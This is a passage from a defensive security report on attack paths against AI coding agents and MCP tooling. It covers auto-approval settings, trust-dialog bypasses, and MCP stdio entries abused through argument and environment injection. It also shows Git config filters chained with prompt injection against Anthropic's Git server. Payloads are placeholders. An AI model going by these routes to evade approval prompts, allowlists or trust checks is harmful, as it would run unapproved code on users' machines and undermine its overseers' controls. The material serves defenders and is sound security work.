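Anthropic's fix, as Donenfeld and Vanunu describe it, only changes when Claude Code sends its requests. If a project can still set the address those requests go to, a user who accepts a malicious project will send their API key to the attacker a few seconds later than before. The trust question is then the only protection, and most people who answer it are probably thinking about the project's code, not about where their key will go.

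### Three kinds of fix

The vendors' fixes work at different points. VS Code asks for approval when an agent writes to a sensitive file, while Claude Code ignores some project settings until the user trusts the project. GitHub has introduced settings that only an administrator can change. The table shows how each fix would have worked against the attacks.

| Attack | Approval for sensitive writes | No project settings before trust | Administrator's setting |
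| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `true` in Copilot's settings | Stops it | No effect, since the agent writes it during the session | Stops it |
| New `mcp.json` in Cursor | Stops it if creation counts as a write | No effect, for the same reason | Needs a rule on MCP servers |
| Approval of MCP servers in Claude Code | No effect, since the file comes with the project | Stops it until the user accepts | Needs a rule on MCP servers |
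| Address in Claude Code | No effect, since the file comes with the project | Stops it until the user accepts | Needs a rule on addresses |

A tool that reads project settings and also lets an agent edit files needs both to require approval for writes and to wait until the user trusts the project before applying its settings. Requiring approval protects against an outsider whose text reaches the agent, while waiting for trust protects against an author of the project.

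Delaying project settings until the user accepts the project is difficult because a program may run other software while it starts. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* describes how Claude Code, before version 1.0.39, could run a project's plugins for Yarn, a package manager, before the user had accepted the project. The flaw did not involve Claude Code's own settings. The program has to check that the user has accepted the project before it starts anything that reads the project's files.

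Claude Code also has to determine which project the user accepted. CraftedSignal's *Claude Code Trust Dialog Bypass via Git Worktree Spoofing* (2026) reports a flaw in how it did this, present from version 2.1.63 until the fix in 2.1.84. The version-control program Git lets several folders share one repository, and a file named `commondir` records where the shared data is. Claude Code used this file to decide whether it was in a trusted project, so, as with the approval of MCP servers, it relied on information that the project itself supplied. A malicious repository could include a `commondir` that pointed to a folder the victim had already trusted, and Claude Code then ran the repository's hooks without asking the victim.

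A setting controlled by an administrator avoids both problems, as long as neither the agent nor the project can write to where it is stored. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced such a setting on 17 June. If an administrator sets `disableBypassPermissionsMode` to "disable", VS Code turns off global automatic approval and the user can't turn it back on. A `true` in a workspace file would then have no effect. VS Code has supported the setting since version 1.122.

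The setting is less complete in Copilot's command-line version. According to GitHub's reference for managed settings, it blocks the options `--yolo` and `--allow-all`, but not `--allow-all-tools` or `--allow-all-paths`. A user can probably skip most of the prompts by combining the remaining options. An administrator who reads only the setting's name might expect it to block those options too.

How safe the setting is also depends on where it is stored. Copilot can fetch the setting from a repository that the company controls. Since June 2026, administrators can also deliver it through device management or, on machines without that, in a JSON file (GitHub, 2026). If the agent runs under an account that can edit the file, the administrator's setting is no safer than the workspace setting it was meant to override.

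### Protections in late 2026

VS Code's default permission level for Copilot, "Manual permissions", asks the developer about any action that no rule or saved approval covers. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes two alternatives. With "Assisted permissions", a language model judges each tool call, and VS Code asks the developer only about calls the model doesn't approve. "Allow all" runs everything. A developer who chooses either alternative for the first time has to confirm a warning.

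VS Code still asks before an agent edits a sensitive file. However, Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* cautions that modes with automatic approval can bypass this check, and that the check isn't guaranteed to stop changes made by terminal commands and other tools. An agent could therefore try to change `.vscode/settings.json` with a shell command. VS Code has an experimental check for commands that write to files, but by default it requires approval only for writes outside the workspace, and `.vscode/settings.json` is inside it. The command would still have to pass the ordinary rules for terminal commands, which Microsoft calls a convenience and not a security boundary.

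A less visible change gives stronger protection against a repeat of the 2025 attack. When a developer permanently approves a terminal command or web address, VS Code saves the approval in the developer's user settings. It passes these settings, but not the workspace settings, to the Agent Host, which runs the agent's sessions. A project therefore can't add its own approvals this way, and neither can an agent that can edit only the project's files. VS Code doesn't have to recognise dangerous approvals in the workspace settings, because it never reads approvals for these sessions from there.

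VS Code can also run terminal commands in a sandbox that limits their access to files and the network. These limits remain in force under "Allow all", so they still apply if an agent turns off the prompts. The feature is still a preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows, and it doesn't cover every tool. The Copilot sandbox also permits outbound network connections by default, so an owner worried about stolen keys has to restrict those connections separately.

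For unfamiliar projects, Microsoft recommends Restricted Mode, which prevents tasks from running automatically and disables some extensions. Since June 2026, VS Code has let developers browse a new folder before deciding whether to trust it. Once they trust a project, MCP servers listed in its `.vscode/mcp.json` or `.mcp.json` can start without another prompt. Microsoft advises developers to read these files before trusting the project and to check changes that other people make to them, but few developers are likely to look at `.mcp.json` every time they download a colleague's work.

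Claude Code also has an administrator's file, `managed-settings.json`, which companies can use to block particular models, according to Anthropic's settings reference. An entry for one version applies to every spelling of its name, including dated names and those that other providers use. An imprecise entry blocks too much rather than too little. For example, "claude-opus-5" also blocks later minor versions such as Opus 5.5, so a company that wants to block only Opus 5 has to write "claude-opus-5-0".

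Rules for one agent don't automatically apply to another in the same editor. VS Code can run Claude and OpenAI's Codex as well as Copilot, but Claude and Codex can't enforce the restrictions a company sets for Copilot, so VS Code disables both agents when those restrictions apply. An administrator can make an exception, but Claude and Codex then run without those restrictions.

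## MCP server entries with approved programs and free arguments

Attackers targeted Cursor's `mcp.json` and Claude Code's `.mcp.json` because both files list programs for the coding tool to start. These programs are servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic created MCP in late 2024. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it.

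Some products that let users or models add MCP servers allow an entry to start only a few approved programs, and they screen the arguments for shell metacharacters. In 2026, researchers got code past both checks by using ordinary features of the approved programs.

### What a server entry contains

An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client is the AI application that uses them. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification defines two standard ways to connect a client to a server. With Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently and receives web requests. With stdio, the client starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output.

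A stdio entry usually looks like this, with an invented package name:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "notes": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["@example/notes-server", "/home/ana/notes"],
      "env": { "NOTES_LANGUAGE": "en" }
    }
  }
}
```

The client starts `npx` with the two arguments and with the variable in its environment. `npx` finds a JavaScript package, downloads it if necessary and runs it. The entry therefore contains a command by design.

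Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* explains why developers like to run MCP servers as local subprocesses. Many tools need local files, Git repositories or a browser, and a local subprocess needs no open network port or separate login. However, anyone who can influence the server's entry can run code on the client's machine. That person is normally the owner on a laptop, but may be any user with an account on a shared server.

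### OX Security's research

The security company OX Security began with GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that let users configure their own stdio server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the researchers entered ordinary system commands in place of an MCP server. GPT Researcher returned an error because no server had answered, but the commands had already run. The researchers first suspected the LangChain library that GPT Researcher used to connect to MCP, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code.

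They went on to look for other products that passed outside input to the same code. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* groups the results by the way an attacker supplies the entry:

| How the attacker supplies the entry | Products with their own listing |
| --- | --- |
| Enters it on a settings page | LangFlow, GPT Researcher, LiteLLM, Agent Zero, LangBot, Fay, Bisheng, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat |
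| Puts code in the arguments of an approved program | Flowise, Upsonic |
| Uses prompt injection to make a coding agent write it | Windsurf |
| Changes a web request to select stdio | DocsGPT, LettaAI |

The advisory also lists three products it doesn't name. Some of the attacks required a login, but Bisheng let anyone register, and LangFlow gave out an access token through a public address.

DocsGPT and LettaAI offered only network connections on their settings pages, but their servers still accepted stdio entries. An attacker could submit a normal entry, intercept the request, change the connection type to stdio and add a program.

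Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* dates the report to 15 April 2026. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* gives these figures:

- commands run on six live production platforms
- more than 30 disclosures to vendors and maintainers, and more than 10 CVEs rated high or critical
- a harmless test version of a malicious server accepted by 9 of 11 MCP registries
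- more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total
- more than 150 million downloads

The six platforms are the strongest evidence, because the researchers ran commands on them. The download figure is a much weaker indication of how many people are at risk. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a competing product, attributes 73 million downloads to Anthropic's Python library, 57 million to LiteLLM and 22 million to FastMCP. These 152 million downloads probably account for most of the total. But an installation can be counted twice if it downloads both FastMCP and the library it depends on, and many installations never accept an entry from a stranger.

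### Anthropic's reply

OX Security asked Anthropic to change the MCP software development kits (SDKs), the official libraries developers use to build clients and servers. OX Security reports that Anthropic declined, described the behaviour as intended and a secure default, and said developers were responsible for sanitizing input. According to ITPro, Anthropic later advised caution with stdio in its security policy.

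The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* similarly states that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The SDK does not protect the client and server from each other, and anyone who runs a server with reduced rights must enforce the isolation themselves. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the protocol's major revision of 28 July 2026 moved still more of the enforcement to developers.

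ITPro also quotes Anthropic as saying that the attack requires "explicit user permission for the file change". This is a reasonable answer for most of the coding agents, which ask before they edit an MCP configuration file. Windsurf was the exception, since a prompt injection could add a server without any user action. The answer doesn't fit a hosted product such as LiteLLM, where the attacker submits the entry and the machine belongs to somebody else.

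OX Security objects that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the danger, and that a change in the SDKs would protect all of their products. It suggests that the SDKs could accept only approved programs, or start servers only from a manifest (a declared description of the server) instead of an arbitrary command. Its own findings weaken the first suggestion, because Flowise and Upsonic already had lists of approved programs. A manifest would be stronger, but somebody would still have to decide whose manifests to trust.

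Obsidian Security attributes the fault to particular products. It considers stdio a vulnerability when a less trusted person or file can determine what a more trusted machine runs, without authorization, isolation or explicit approval. This test is more useful than asking whether MCP itself is vulnerable. Under it, a shared platform that accepts a server entry from any user is vulnerable, even though the same entry is not a vulnerability when an owner adds it to a private laptop.

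### Flowise's four checks

Flowise is an open-source program for building AI agents by connecting models and tools in a visual editor. In March 2025, its developers added a Custom MCP tool that started any program a user specified, without a sandbox. In September, GitLab's *GHSA-6933-jpx5-q87q* (2025) warned that a default installation didn't require a login.

The developers then added a set of checks and switched them on by default. Obsidian Security describes four:

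| Check | What it blocked | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program allowlist | Everything except `node`, `npx`, `python`, `python3` and `docker` | Any code that these programs can run |
| Argument check | Dangerous file paths and attempts to climb out of a folder | Package names and options |
| Character screen | Shell metacharacters and chained commands | Harmful arguments made of ordinary characters |
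| Environment denylist | Changes to critical variables such as `PATH` | Variables missing from the list |

Upsonic, another product for building agents, had a similar allowlist that included `npm` and `npx`. According to OX Security's *Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) & Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625)*, both products also rejected special characters.

The approved programs are general-purpose tools for running code. Python and Node.js can run program text supplied in an option, and a package runner can pass a command from an option to a shell. OX Security used an option of `npx` to run its own command. The checks accepted the entry because `npx` was on the allowlist and the argument contained no forbidden characters.

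Obsidian Security reported a simpler route that needed no unusual option. An attacker could publish a package and pass its name to `npx`, or pass a code repository or web address instead. People normally use `npx` this way, and a malicious entry differs from a legitimate one only in who wrote the package. A character screen can't detect that from the package's name.

Both reports received the number CVE-2026-40933. OSV's *CVE-2026-40933* (2026) rates the flaw 9.9 out of 10 because any logged-in user could take over the server, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-40933* (2026) lists version 3.1.0 as the fix. Upsonic's flaw is CVE-2026-30625. OX Security demonstrated it in version 0.71.6 and reports that Upsonic responded by warning users from version 0.72.0 onward. The warning may help an honest user about to paste in an unfamiliar entry, but it doesn't stop an attacker.

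### Why removing the shell isn't enough

A stdio client can prevent command injection by starting the program with a list of arguments, so that no shell parses them. Argument injection is still possible. Suppose that a product has approved `python3`, and an attacker controls the arguments. In this example, OPTION stands for an option that tells Python to run the next argument as program text:

```text
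["python3", "OPTION", "PLACEHOLDER"]
```

The operating system delivers both arguments exactly as written, and Python runs the placeholder as code.

If an approved package runner has an option that passes text to a shell, it can start a shell even when the client doesn't use one. The attacker may not need any metacharacters, since a single command can consist of letters and spaces. The Windows exception for batch files also applies, because `npx` is normally a batch file on Windows.

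Putting a bare `--` before the attacker's arguments does little here, because an interpreter or package runner may treat the next argument as the name of the code to run.

Flowise's developers tried to close the gap by blocking risky options. Obsidian Security had recommended disabling stdio by default, but the developers replied that they wanted to "limit what we know is bad" without removing features people relied on. Obsidian Security notes that the change also disrupted legitimate uses. The sample entry in Flowise's form contained a blocked option, which lets `npx` install a package without asking for confirmation.

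### Environment variables as options

An entry could still skip the confirmation after the developers blocked that option, because `npm` and `npx` also read their settings from environment variables. Researchers at Obsidian Security found a variable with the same effect and tested it in Flowise 3.1.2, which included the block. They didn't report this bypass because they expected that if one variable was fixed, another would work.

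Environment variables can also change which code runs without changing the arguments. `PATH` can lead a bare `npx` to a different file, and other variables set where an interpreter looks for modules, so a familiar script can load unfamiliar code. OSV's *CVE-2026-73601* (2026), published in August, describes another way to run commands in Flowise versions before 3.1.3 through environment variables and arguments.

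A denylist would have to cover every approved program's dangerous variables, while an allowlist for a particular server can be very short. The invented notes server needs only `NOTES_LANGUAGE`, so the client can reject every other variable. The client should also check the value, because some servers may use a permitted variable to choose a file or a web address.

By default, ExMCP, an MCP library, passes a server only a small allowlist of the environment variables that the client inherits. This can keep the client's API keys away from a server that doesn't need them. But ExMCP also passes any variable that the caller sets explicitly, so the default wouldn't stop an attacker who writes the entry's `env` field.

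### What an approval has to cover

A client can also ask a person to approve a server before starting it, but the approval has to apply to the server that actually starts. OX Security's list of related flaws found by others includes CVE-2025-54136 in Cursor. The list doesn't describe the flaw, but by the usual account, Cursor tied the approval to the entry's name. Someone with access to a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace its command while keeping the name. Cursor would run the new command without asking again.

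Adding the program to the approval record would catch that replacement if the new entry used a different program. It would miss a change from one `npx` package to another. Adding the arguments would catch the new package but miss a variable that makes `npx` behave differently. The table shows which later changes would trigger a new question:

| What changes after approval | Approval covers the name | Name and program | Name, program and arguments | Name, program, arguments and environment |
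| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arguments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Environment variables | No | No | No | Yes |

An approval therefore has to cover the exact program, all of its arguments in order and its environment variables. The client can save a hash of these fields and check it just before each launch. The client should record the program's full path instead of its bare name, and include the working directory if the entry can set one, since the same relative path can point to a different file in another directory.

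MCP's rules for clients cover only part of this problem. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires clients with one-click installation to show the exact command and all arguments, without shortening them, and to wait for explicit approval. The proposal doesn't mention environment variables. It also applies only to new installations, so a client could follow it and still accept a later change to an approved entry. MCP's *Security Best Practices* repeats the requirement and recommends highlighting suspicious commands and running servers in a sandbox.

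Approval also has to come before anything runs. Flowise has a menu that lists the tools an MCP server offers, and it must start the server to fill in the list. Obsidian Security found that the menu loaded as soon as a user imported a chatflow. An attacker could share a chatflow with a malicious server entry, and Flowise would start the program in that entry when the user imported it, without asking for approval or waiting for the user to save or run anything.

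Even when an approval prompt is complete and timely, its protection depends on the user recognizing a harmful command. Few users know every option of `npx`, and a malicious package can have a sensible name. Delimarsky acknowledges that people may approve harmful commands despite the warnings.

### Comparing the remedies

On a shared platform, the safest way to let a user or model choose an MCP server is to accept only an identifier. An administrator writes the complete entries in advance, and the user or model selects one by name, such as "notes". The platform's server looks up the program, arguments and variables, and rejects any request that supplies them. This would also have stopped the altered requests to DocsGPT and LettaAI, provided that the check ran on the platform's server. OX Security recommends pre-configured commands for products that can't block outside input completely. However,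 users have to ask an administrator for each new MCP server.

Some servers need a value that differs between users, such as the folder in the notes example. The administrator can leave that argument open in an otherwise fixed entry, but the product then needs a rule to check it. The rule might require an existing folder inside the user's area and reject anything that starts with a hyphen.

A product that lets users choose the program needs a much larger set of rules, one for each approved program. The rule for `npx` could accept one package from an approved list, followed by that package's arguments, and reject every option it doesn't recognise. This fails closed, unlike Flowise's list of risky options. The rule has to parse the arguments the way `npx` does, including abbreviations and options joined to their values. A general rule for Python is hardly possible if users can supply their own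 scripts, because running the script is the purpose of the entry.

Neither fixed entries nor argument rules control what is inside a package. If the entry gives only the package's name, `npx` may later download a newer version, and the approval record won't show the change. Pinning the package to an exact version prevents this. The packages it depends on need pinning too, which usually means installing everything in advance from a file that records versions and hashes. Pinning keeps the code the same but doesn't show that the original code was safe. OX Security got its test server into most of the registries it tried, so a registry listing is weak evidence of safety.

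A sandbox limits the damage when the other checks fail, because it restricts running code however that code got in. It has to separate the MCP server from the product that starts it. Running all of Flowise in one container protects some of the host, but a malicious server in the same container can still read Flowise's stored credentials. The sandbox also has to allow some file access, since many people choose stdio because they want a tool to work with their files. An entry that can start `docker` with its own arguments may be able to create a new container with access to the host's files.

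OX Security notes that an attacker can misuse even a well-isolated server to mine cryptocurrency or relay network traffic. Limits on processing time and outbound connections reduce such misuse, but the owner still pays for whatever the attacker runs.

LiteLLM's developers fixed CVE-2026-30623 more simply, by letting only administrators' keys reach the code that starts programs. Ordinary users' keys could previously reach it too. An administrator can still enter any command, and so can an attacker with a stolen administrator's key. This is a sensible fix for a platform whose ordinary users have no reason to add local servers, and it doesn't require anyone to predict what `npx` will accept. Flowise's operators can go further and disable stdio by setting `CUSTOM_MCP_PROTOCOL` to `sse`, as Obsidian Security recommends. The Flowise flaw didn't affect the company's own cloud service, which has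 stdio disabled.

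## Git settings that hold commands

An MCP configuration file lists programs to start, so a tool can treat every entry as dangerous. Git's configuration is harder to guard because it mixes settings that start programs with settings for line endings and compression.

### Commands among ordinary settings

Git reads settings at several levels. System settings apply to everyone on the machine, global settings to one user, and local settings to one repository, in its `.git/config` file. The `-c` option supplies a setting for a single command. If a setting has different values at two levels, Git normally uses the value from the narrower one.

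Here is an invented local configuration:

```ini
[core]
    abbrev = 12
    pager = less -S
    sshCommand = ssh -i ~/.ssh/work_key
    fsmonitor = true
[filter "tidy"]
    clean = tidy-program
[include]
    path = ../shared-settings
```

The `abbrev` setting only determines how many characters Git shows of its long identifiers. The other settings can all lead to a program:

- **Pager:** `core.pager` names the program that displays long output. According to Git's *core.adoc*, the manual text for this group of settings, a shell interprets the value. Git may also put a variable in front, so that the shell receives `LESS=FRX less -S`.
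- **SSH command:** `core.sshCommand` replaces the usual `ssh` program when Git fetches from or pushes to another machine. Developers can use it to choose a different key for each project.
- **File-system monitor:** `core.fsmonitor` speeds up Git by reporting which files have changed. The value `true` turns on a built-in monitor, and a file path makes Git run the program at that location.
- **Content filter:** A clean filter processes a file when somebody stages it, which means marking it for the next commit. A smudge filter works in the other direction, when Git writes a stored version back to the project folder. Git runs both through a shell, as Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains.

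Git 2.35.1 and earlier don't recognise boolean values for `core.fsmonitor`, so they treat "true" as the name of a program to run. Most Unix systems have a harmless program with that name, so the usual result is a slower or incomplete status report. But a schema that accepts only "true" or "false" for this setting still gives these versions a program name.

Some settings make Git run code without naming a program. `core.hooksPath` holds the path to a directory, and Git runs the programs in it, called hooks, at points such as just before a commit. A schema would describe this value as a directory, and a developer compiling a denylist of commands could easily overlook it.

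Other settings load more files. According to Git's *Documentation/config.txt*, `include.path` inserts the contents of another file as if they were written at that point. Git resolves relative paths from the configuration file's directory, so `../shared-settings` in the example is an ordinary file in the project folder. Anyone who can change that file can set `core.pager` without touching `.git/config`. `includeIf` loads a file only if a condition is met, such as the repository being in a particular directory, so moving a repository can change its settings.

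A content filter also needs settings in two files. The configuration defines the filter's command, and an attributes file, usually `.gitattributes`, assigns the filter to particular files. Cloning a project copies its `.gitattributes` but not its `.git/config`. A stranger's project can therefore assign a filter called "tidy" to its files, but no command runs unless the user's own configuration defines that filter.

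### What a character screen would reject

The documentation recommends setting the pager to `less -S` to cut off long lines, or to `less -+F` to stop `less` from quitting when the text fits on one screen. Both values contain a space and an option. The table shows how OpenClaw's screen for program names, described earlier, would treat several pager values, next to a looser screen that rejects only shell metacharacters.

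| Value of `core.pager` | OpenClaw's screen | Looser screen | Is it legitimate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `less` | Accepts | Accepts | Yes |
| `less -S` | Rejects, because of the space | Accepts | Yes |
| `/usr/bin/less -S` | Accepts, because of the slash | Accepts | Yes |
| A colouring program piped into `less` | Rejects | Rejects | Yes |
| `planted-program` | Accepts | Accepts | No |
| `python3 OPTION PLACEHOLDER` | Rejects, because of the space | Accepts | No |

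Neither screen separates the legitimate values from the harmful ones. A screen that stops the last value has to forbid spaces or options, so it also rejects the documented `less -S`. It still accepts `planted-program`, which looks as ordinary as `less`. A screen strict enough to be safe would therefore have to reject `less` too. A tool could instead offer a short list of complete values, such as `less` and `less -S`.

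A general rule against leading hyphens would also reject valid values for settings that can't run commands. `core.compression` accepts -1 for the default level, and `core.whitespace` uses a hyphen to turn off a check, as in `-trailing-space`. For `core.compression`, accepting only numbers from -1 to 9 works better than screening for suspicious values.

A path allowlist suits Git's ordinary settings, but a denylist of the settings that hold commands is hard to write because users choose part of some names. The filter in the example is called "tidy", but it could have any name. Similarly, `pager.blame` sets a pager only for the `blame` command, and other commands have their own pager settings. The denylist would need patterns that match whole families of settings, and it would have to ignore case in most of each name, as Git does.

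### Protected configuration

Git ignores a few sensitive settings in a repository's own configuration file and honours them only from protected configuration, which consists of the system, global and command levels. In July 2022, the developer Glen Choo changed Git's documentation to define protected configuration and give the reasons for it.

Choo argues that ignoring the trusted levels would help little, because an attacker who controls them can do plenty of harm without Git. Local settings are easier for an attacker to control. For example, `git upload-pack`, which sends a repository's contents to whoever fetches them, often runs in repositories that its user doesn't control. It needs some of those repositories' settings to work, so it ignores only `uploadpack.packObjectsHook`, which names a program.

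When Choo wrote the definition, only that setting fully met it. Git has since added two security checks, `safe.directory` and `safe.bareRepository`. But Git still honours most settings at every level, and the documentation for version 2.51 lists no such limit on the pager, the SSH command, the file-system monitor or the hooks directory. A local `core.sshCommand` therefore works, which developers need if they keep a separate key for one project.

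Choo's reason for trusting the global level doesn't apply to an agent that can change settings but has no shell, because such an agent may be unable to do harm without Git. If its configuration-change tool writes to the global file, Git trusts the agent's values as much as the user's and applies them in every repository that doesn't override them. A tool for Git settings should therefore let the agent change only harmless settings at the global level, even though Git classifies that level as protected.

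The environment variable `GIT_SSH_COMMAND` overrides `core.sshCommand` at any configuration level, and `GIT_PAGER` overrides `core.pager`. An attacker who controls the `env` field of an MCP server entry could set these variables without editing a Git setting.

### The ownership check

By default, Git also refuses to read the configuration of a repository that belongs to another user, or to run its hooks. Users can list exceptions in `safe.directory`, as Git's *safe.adoc* explains. The default prevents an attack described by Choo, in which somebody without administrator rights creates a repository at `C:\.git` on a shared Windows machine. Without this restriction, when another user's command prompt automatically runs Git to show the current branch, Git finds that repository and applies its settings.

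The check compares owners and doesn't examine the settings. If an agent runs under the user's account, everything it writes belongs to the user, so Git accepts without warning any new repository the agent creates, even one with a harmful configuration. The same is true of a project that the user unpacks from a downloaded archive, which can contain a complete `.git` folder.

Setting `safe.directory` to `*` turns off Git's ownership check for every repository, and a directory path ending in `/*` turns it off for every repository below that directory. OpenClaw's screen would reject `*` alone but accept `/srv/*`. Git ignores this setting in a repository's own config file, but a tool with write access to the global config file can change it there.

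The check is also looser under `sudo`, which on Unix runs a command with full administrator rights. Git then accepts repositories that belong to the user who ran `sudo` as well as those that belong to the administrator, so that the common installation command `sudo make install` works. If the installation calls Git, a command hidden in the user's repository could therefore run with full rights.

`safe.bareRepository` controls which bare repositories Git will use. A bare repository has no project folder, and its configuration file needn't be inside a folder named `.git`. An attacker can therefore store a bare repository among a project's ordinary files, and cloning the project copies its configuration too. If the user runs Git inside that folder, Git reads the attacker's settings. The value `explicit` prevents this by limiting Git to bare repositories that the user names in the command or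 the environment. The default, `all`, leaves this protection off. A file-writing tool that blocks only `.git` folders can still write a bare repository's configuration file elsewhere in the project.

### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic maintains `mcp-server-git`, a reference MCP server that gives a model tools for Git, such as `git_diff` to show changes and `git_add` to stage files. In January 2026, the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in the server. An attacker could exploit them through prompt injection, for example with text in a project's README file.

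| | CVE-2025-68143 | CVE-2025-68144 | CVE-2025-68145 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw | `git_init` could create a repository anywhere | `git_diff` and `git_checkout` passed unscreened arguments to Git | The server didn't enforce its limit to one repository |
| Fix | Removal of the tool | Checks on the argument | A check on the file path |
| Fixed version | 2025.9.25 | 2025.12.18 | 2025.12.18 |

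An owner could limit the server to one repository by starting it with the `--repository` option. Each request from the model also contained a path, but the server did not check it against this limit, so the model could work on any repository that the server's account could reach. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the fixed server finds the real locations of the requested and permitted paths, following symbolic links, and refuses requests that lead outside the permitted repository.

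Git's own settings can still complicate such a comparison. `core.worktree` sets the directory that holds a repository's project files, and Git uses that directory even if it is unrelated to the repository. A repository in the permitted place could therefore make Git work on files elsewhere, unless the server also checks that setting.

The `git_init` tool had no limit on location, so it could turn any accessible folder into a repository and make the files in it available to the server's other tools. According to OSV's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025), the developers removed the tool because the server was meant only for existing repositories. NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail* shows a score of 6.5, with no damage to the server itself and high damage to other systems. That fits a tool whose only direct effect is to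 prepare a folder for later operations.

The `git_diff` flaw was an argument injection. The tool was meant to take a branch or commit name, but it passed whatever the model supplied to Git, including options. One Git option writes the result to a file, so a tool for viewing changes could overwrite any file its account could write to, usually leaving it empty. An owner who lets viewing tools run without approval would have seen no prompt.

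According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the fixed server rejects any argument that starts with a hyphen and checks that any other argument is a valid Git reference. The hyphen rule doesn't block any valid branch names, because Git doesn't allow them to start with a hyphen. The server can also look up what a reference points to, but it has no equivalent lookup for a pager command. In September 2026, OSV's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* (2026) reported that three tools in another developer's Git server also lacked the hyphen check.

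Records of these flaws disagree in small ways. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) gives the fixed version as 2025.12.17, which wasn't out at the time, while the later advisory gives 2025.12.18. GitLab scores the argument injection at 7.1 and the missing path check at 8.1, but The Hacker News (2026) reverses the two scores. GitLab's order fits its assessment that the path flaw exposes data as well as allowing changes.

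In the 2025.12.18 release, `git_add` also still accepted relative paths that led outside the repository, so a model could stage a private file and later push it to another machine. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-27735* lists 2026.1.14 as the fixed version. The developers replaced a library function with Git's own `add` command, which itself rejects files outside the repository.

### Harm from permitted operations

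Cyata reported the missing location checks on 24 June 2025, and the report was labeled only "informative" the next day. The researchers then looked for more serious consequences. On 6 July they sent a second report with the argument injection and a way to run code, and Anthropic reopened the case later that month. The first report was probably judged on what the missing checks allowed on their own, which was mainly to let the model read files it shouldn't see.

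They found that, as a consequence, a model could make a file disappear from another program's folder without any delete operation. The model could use `git_init` to turn the folder into a repository, commit the file on one branch, and switch to a branch without it. Git would then remove the file from the folder, as it normally does. A copy would remain in the repository, but the program could no longer find its file.

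To run code, the model needed a second tool that could write files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server or the editor's own writing tool. The researchers considered writing a hook, but a hook file needs execute permission, which these tools didn't grant. A content filter doesn't need that permission, because Git reads the filter's command from the configuration and passes it to a shell.

| Operation | Tool | Usual effect | Effect in this sequence |
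| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create a repository | Git server | An empty repository | Git will read a configuration file in this folder |
| Write text files | File-writing tool | Text on the disk | The configuration defines a filter and assigns it to files |
| Stage a file | Git server | Git records the contents | Git runs the filter's command |

The file-writing tool can stay inside its permitted folder throughout. The Git server receives a normal request to stage a normal file, with no option or metacharacter in it. Cyata's headline claim of code execution therefore applies to the tools in combination. With the Git server alone, a model could read and destroy files, but Cyata doesn't report a way to run a command.

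Removing `git_init` took away one way to prepare a folder, but Git still runs any filter defined in an existing repository's configuration. If a file-writing tool can edit `.git/config` there, the rest of the sequence still works. According to Cyata, some routes for writing files are more restricted now than they were during the research.

### Checking the resulting state

A check on single operations fails here because an operation's effect depends on what is already on the disk. Suppose a developer tests each operation in a clean repository:

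```text
stage(clean)            no program runs
write(clean)            no program runs
stage(write(clean))     the filter's command runs
```

Both operations pass when the developer tests them separately. Testing every combination isn't practical, because a dozen operations make 144 ordered pairs and 1,728 ordered triples, and each operation can take many arguments. A rule against staging right after writing would block a coding agent's normal work.

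A check can instead enforce a condition on the state, such as "every command that Git could run in this repository has the owner's approval". If the condition holds at the start and the software refuses any operation that would break it, it still holds after any sequence of operations. In the example, the software would refuse the write even though the write itself runs nothing. OpenClaw's guard used the same idea when it compared the configuration before and after a patch, but it had to cover only one configuration and one tool.

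For Git, the check would need to know much more:

- **The effective settings.** These come from every level, from included files and from environment variables. Git can print them with the file each one came from (`git config --list --show-origin`), which avoids writing a second parser. The attributes files need a separate look.
- **The command-bearing settings in the installed version.** Otherwise the check may misread a value such as `true` for the file-system monitor.
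- **The contents of the programs.** If an approved filter runs a script in the project folder, an agent can edit the script and leave every setting unchanged.
- **The owner's normal values.** Many repositories have legitimate filters. Git LFS, a common extension for large files, depends on them.
- **The changes made through every tool.** The Git server doesn't see what the file-writing tool does, so the check belongs in the MCP client, which passes on the requests to both, or in the operating system.

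The Git server could also override dangerous settings each time it runs a command. According to Git's documentation, setting `core.hooksPath` to `/dev/null` with `-c` disables all hooks, though this is usually only for experts. Disabling them would also skip the project's legitimate pre-commit checks. Overriding works for settings with fixed names, but for filters the server would first have to find their names.

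Separate user accounts may be a simpler protection. If the file-writing tool runs under an account that can edit the project's files but not its `.git` folder, the agent can assign a filter in `.gitattributes` but can't define the filter's command. If the agent creates its own repository, that repository belongs to the tool's account, and Git's ownership check refuses it when the project's owner runs Git there. For this to work, the owner has to set up shared file permissions and keep included settings and filter scripts out of the folders the agent can edit.

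## Ingress-nginx and the screening of annotation values

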